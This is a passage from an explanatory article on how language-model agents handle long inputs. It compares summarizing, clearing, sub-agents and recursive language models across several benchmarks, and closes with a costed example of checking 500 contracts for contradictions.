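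Retrieval can also make up for a model's smaller size. Qiu cites experiments by Shao and colleagues in which a smaller model with a searchable document collection outperformed a larger model without one in some settings, using the same amount of training computation.

### Summarizing or clearing an agent's history

An agent's context fills up because every search result and program output is added to the history. With compaction, when the history reaches a set length, the system asks the model to summarize it, then starts a new conversation with only the original task and the summary. A more drastic method, clearing, deletes all earlier tool calls and results and starts again from the original question.

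Clearing the context has done better than summarizing it on BrowseComp, a test of questions that take long web searches. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 67.6% with clearing and 60.2% with summaries, both triggered when the 128,000-token window was 80% full. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 66.0% with clearing and 57.0% with summaries for another open model on 200 of the questions. The agent took 302 steps with clearing and 131 with summaries, so part of the gain may come from searching longer.

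A case in *AgentSwing* (2026) shows how summarizing and clearing the history can both fail. After 23 turns of a search involving several rappers, the history contained some wrong guesses and one promising new clue. The summary kept the leading wrong guess, and clearing sent the agent back to a broad search. Keeping only the most recent turns preserved the clue, and the agent found the answer. *GLM-5* (2026) also keeps recent turns, but clears the history if the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens. This combination scored 75.9% on BrowseComp, better than clearing alone.

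*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) finds that clearing earlier, at a lower threshold, leads to fewer inconclusive searches but more tool calls and more unfinished runs. Clearing also helps less on harder searches. In *LoHoSearch* (2026), clearing combined with checking the answer against every condition in the question raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 14.0 points on BrowseComp, but by only 6.8 points, to 16.8%, on the paper's own questions, which are harder.

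DeepSeek still used clearing after building a model with a million-token window. In V4's web-search tests, it limited the context to 512,000 tokens and each run to 500 steps. On BrowseComp, it used the same clearing strategy as for V3.2, and with maximum thinking Pro scored 83.4% and Flash 73.2%. *DeepSeek-V4* gives no score without clearing, so the benefit is unknown. It reports that accuracy on MRCR declines visibly beyond 128,000 tokens, so clearing could help long before the window is full.

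Belcak and colleagues found that summaries that gave equal weight to everything so far were a poor basis for further work. The best summaries contained a nearly verbatim copy of the task, the agent's current activity and next steps, a plan, the conditions for finishing, and pointers to any files the agent would need.

### Splitting work among sub-agents

A main agent can divide a task among sub-agents. Each works in its own context and returns a short report, so the main agent's context contains the reports but not the pages they are based on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a related design, in which a model opens a new context for each subproblem and passes back only the answer. In the comparison on 200 BrowseComp questions, *Step 3.5 Flash* ranks a team of agents above both clearing and summarizing.

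Sub-agents risk a fidelity failure when a report leaves something out. They also risk a selection failure when the main agent divides the material badly. For example, if two contracts that need comparing go to different sub-agents, no agent compares them. The main agent also usually has to write out every assignment in words, which limits the number of sub-agents it can use.

### Recursive language models

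Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, remove that limit by letting the model hand out assignments through code. The method works as follows:

1. The system stores the whole input as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only the input's length, its first few characters and how to access it.
2. The model writes code that searches the text or splits it into pieces.
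3. The code can call a language model on each piece, in a loop of thousands of calls if necessary, and store the answers in new variables.
4. The system runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of what it prints.
5. The model writes more code until it has a final answer.

The method deletes nothing, but only what the main model's code prints enters its context. The table shows accuracy and average cost per question with GPT-5 on four tasks. The smaller GPT-5-mini handled the sub-calls. CodeQA contains questions about collections of program files, and BrowseComp-Plus requires combining information from a few of 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model has to classify almost every entry in a list and count the results. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find all the pairs of entries that meet some condition, and the table gives F1 scores instead of accuracy.

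| Method | CodeQA, 23K–4.2M tokens | BrowseComp-Plus, 6M–11M | OOLONG, 131K | OOLONG-Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Whole input plus keyword search | 22.0 ($0.06) | 51.0 ($0.71) | 38.0 ($0.61) | 24.7 ($0.75) |
| Repeated summaries | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| Input as a variable, no sub-calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
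| One level of sub-calls | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Up to three levels | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

Only the last two columns are a fair comparison with a long prompt, because many of the other inputs exceed GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens. On OOLONG, sub-calls raise accuracy by 12 points at three times the cost. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 fails almost completely with the input in its prompt, even though the input is only 32,000 tokens long, a small part of its window. Summaries also fail, because any entry may pair with any other, so none is safe to drop. However, the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries, which puts that method at a disadvantage.

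On the search tasks, keeping the input outside the prompt accounts for most of the gain. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-5 when the documents were in a file, slightly higher than any recursive version. It scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

Two studies from 2026 reach more skeptical conclusions. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two open models, testing them on OOLONG inputs of up to 65,000 tokens and on finding a single hidden fact. The scores are in percent.

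| Method | OOLONG, DeepSeek-V3.2 | OOLONG, Kimi K2 | Hidden fact, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Hidden fact, Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the prompt | 0.0 | 86.6 | 100 | 100 |
| One level of sub-calls | 42.1 | 60.0 | 85 | 90 |
| Two levels | 33.7 | 55.0 | 70 | 90 |

Recursion helped only DeepSeek-V3.2 on OOLONG, and even that gain is doubtful. Wang found that the model had worked out the answers without recursion but scored zero because it didn't give them in the required format. Recursion was also slow. DeepSeek-V3.2 took 3.6 seconds to find the hidden fact directly, 89 seconds with one level of sub-calls and 345 seconds with two. In one run, when asked for "magic numbers", it ignored the text and gave the ones from nuclear physics. With 20 questions per condition and a single run, small differences could be due to chance, but Kimi K2's 27-point loss on OOLONG is hard to attribute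 to chance.

*Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues, Apple, 2026) argues that recursion isn't the main source of the gains. In the paper's own runs with GPT-5, switching off sub-calls raised accuracy from 59.5% to 65.2% on CodeQA and from 86.0% to 89.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, but lowered it from 53.0% to 50.5% on OOLONG. On inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens, the recursive method often did worse than the plain model. It was also less useful for questions about documents and conversations than for questions about code and structured data, which a program can navigate by searching.

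The Apple team got better results by making eight attempts without sub-calls and choosing among them by agreement, stated confidence and length. The attempts ran in parallel, so they took about as long as one recursive run, but they needed far more computation than a single attempt. The team also didn't test OOLONG-Pairs, the task where Zhang and colleagues found the largest benefit from sub-calls. Recursion therefore seems worthwhile mainly when a question requires a judgment about nearly every part of the input.

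### Short contexts against the whole input

Belcak and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one condition, the model received the input in its prompt. In the other, it searched the input in files, with its context limited to 16,000 tokens, and summarized when it got close to the limit. LOONG contains questions about sets of reports, legal cases or papers, and BABILong contains short facts hidden in books. The table shows scores in percent and the cost of each whole test at list prices, with the full-input results first.

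| Test | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Cost, Opus | Cost, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 → 67.6 | 70.8 → 72.6 | $275 → $185 | $79 → $90 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 83.0 | $52 → $27 | $38 → $12 |
| LOONG | 70.1 → 79.3 | 79.3 → 82.7 | $1,368 → $502 | $1,090 → $423 |
| RULER, 256K and 500K | 62.5 → 95.7 | 65.5 → 96.4 | $880 → $103 | $726 → $45 |
| BABILong, 64K to 1M | 67.1 → 92.0 | 70.7 → 94.0 | $361 → $57 | $284 → $16 |

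The largest gains are probably misleading, because the full-input condition seems to have cut off or skipped much of the text for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus has a window of 200,000 tokens, so it can't have read the RULER inputs in full. GPT-5.6 Sol has room for a million, but it processed only about 126,000 tokens per question on BABILong, where the average input has about 390,000 if the questions are spread evenly over the five input lengths. LongBench v2 isn't a clean comparison either, because Opus processed about 560,000 tokens per question in the full-input condition, which is only possible if it made several calls.

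AA-LCR is the best test here, because its inputs of about 100,000 tokens fit into both windows. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well with short and long contexts, and the short ones cost less than a third as much. Opus scored 19 points higher with short contexts, but it also wrote about 3,000 tokens per question when it searched, compared with fewer than 500 when everything was in the prompt. The extra reasoning may explain some of its gain. The experiments are good evidence that short contexts needn't reduce accuracy on such questions, but weaker evidence that they improve it.

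Belcak and colleagues compared coding agents that kept their full history with agents limited to between 16,000 and 48,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, Opus solved 70.0% with its full history and 68.8% to 74.8% with a limit. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84.4% with its full history and 84.6% to 88.8% with a limit. But half the full-history runs stayed below about 32,000 tokens for Opus and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of these tasks never produced a long context. On multi-step questions about Wikipedia articles, every limit lowered scores slightly, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. Some smaller open models performed badly under the tightest limit. Qwen3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on SWE-bench because it wrote so much that it made little progress between summaries.

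Short contexts didn't always save money at list prices. On SWE-bench, they cut the bill for Opus from $420 to between $296 and $380 but raised GPT's from $168 to at least $184, partly because GPT wrote more. The paper's much larger claimed savings, up to 233-fold, assume that providers would pass on the lower cost of serving short contexts. In the paper's measurements of three open models, a generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much to serve with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. The difference should be smaller for a design like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose computation per token barely grows with context length.

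### Details that matter only later

The main objection to summaries is that they discard information before it is clear what will be needed, and this also applies to pooling inside a model. Belcak and colleagues concede this with the example of an agent that tosses a coin repeatedly. A fixed-size summary can't hold every result, so the agent will eventually fail when someone asks for the outcome of a particular toss. Their solution is to save the whole history in a file that the agent can search.

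This solves the coin problem because the question states exactly what to look up. It is less reliable when nothing prompts the agent to look. In the earlier example of a contract with an exception for foreign buyers, if the agent's summary leaves out the exception, the agent later needs a reason to search the contract on file. If the text were still in the context, attention could pick up the exception without a deliberate search.

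Some knowledge is also hard to summarize. Epoch AI argues that very long contexts could let a model learn a job from experience, much as an employee does, and estimates that about 40 million tokens of text and audio might cover months of work. A written summary of those months would lose much of the detail about how the work gets done. Saved records preserve that detail, but it is hard to search them for a habit or a sense of what usually goes wrong.

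Qiu expects better models to reduce the need for hand-built methods of condensing and selecting text. Access to outside information should remain valuable, because a longer context window doesn't let a system read emails it can't open.

### Contradictions among 500 contracts

Suppose each of the 500 contracts has 1,800 tokens. Together they have 900,000 tokens and just fit into a million-token window. Any two contracts might contradict each other, so there are 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs to check. The table shows the cost of reading the text at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens.

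| Method | Tokens read | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 0.9 million | $3.60 | utilization |
| Retrieve 100 passages of 200 tokens | 0.02 million | $0.08 | selection |
| Read in order, summarizing every 50 contracts | about 0.9 million | about $3.60 | fidelity |
| 10 sub-agents with 50 contracts each | 0.9 million | $3.60 | selection |
| 45 sub-agents with 100 contracts each | 8.1 million | $32 | utilization |
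| One call for every pair | 449 million | $1,796 | very little, apart from cost |
| Table of clauses, then check 300 pairs | 2 million | $8 | fidelity |

With one long prompt, the model has all the evidence but must find a few conflicts among 124,750 pairs of similar texts. This task resembles OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 failed at a much shorter length. Newer models may do better, but a count from a single prompt would be hard to trust.

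Retrieval finds only contracts that use the expected words. A running summary may drop contract 12's exclusive rights in France long before contract 430 grants them to someone else. Ten sub-agents with 50 contracts each can compare only 12,250 pairs, about a tenth of the total. To cover every pair, the system can give each of 45 sub-agents a different combination of two 50-contract groups, but then it reads each contract nine times.

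The thorough method that needs the least computation is one a recursive language model could write as code. The program calls a model once per contract to record the product, region, exclusivity, dates and exceptions in a table. Ordinary code then compares all 124,750 pairs of rows in moments. If 300 pairs seem to conflict, the program calls a model to read both contracts in each of those pairs in full, which filters out most false alarms.

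This method misses any contradiction that the table has no column for. For example, one contract might promise a distributor the lowest price the company offers anyone, while another gives a different distributor a lower price. A longer prompt can help here. The model could first read 100 of the contracts together, for $0.72, to learn which kinds of clause can clash, and the program could then add columns for those clauses for all 500 contracts.
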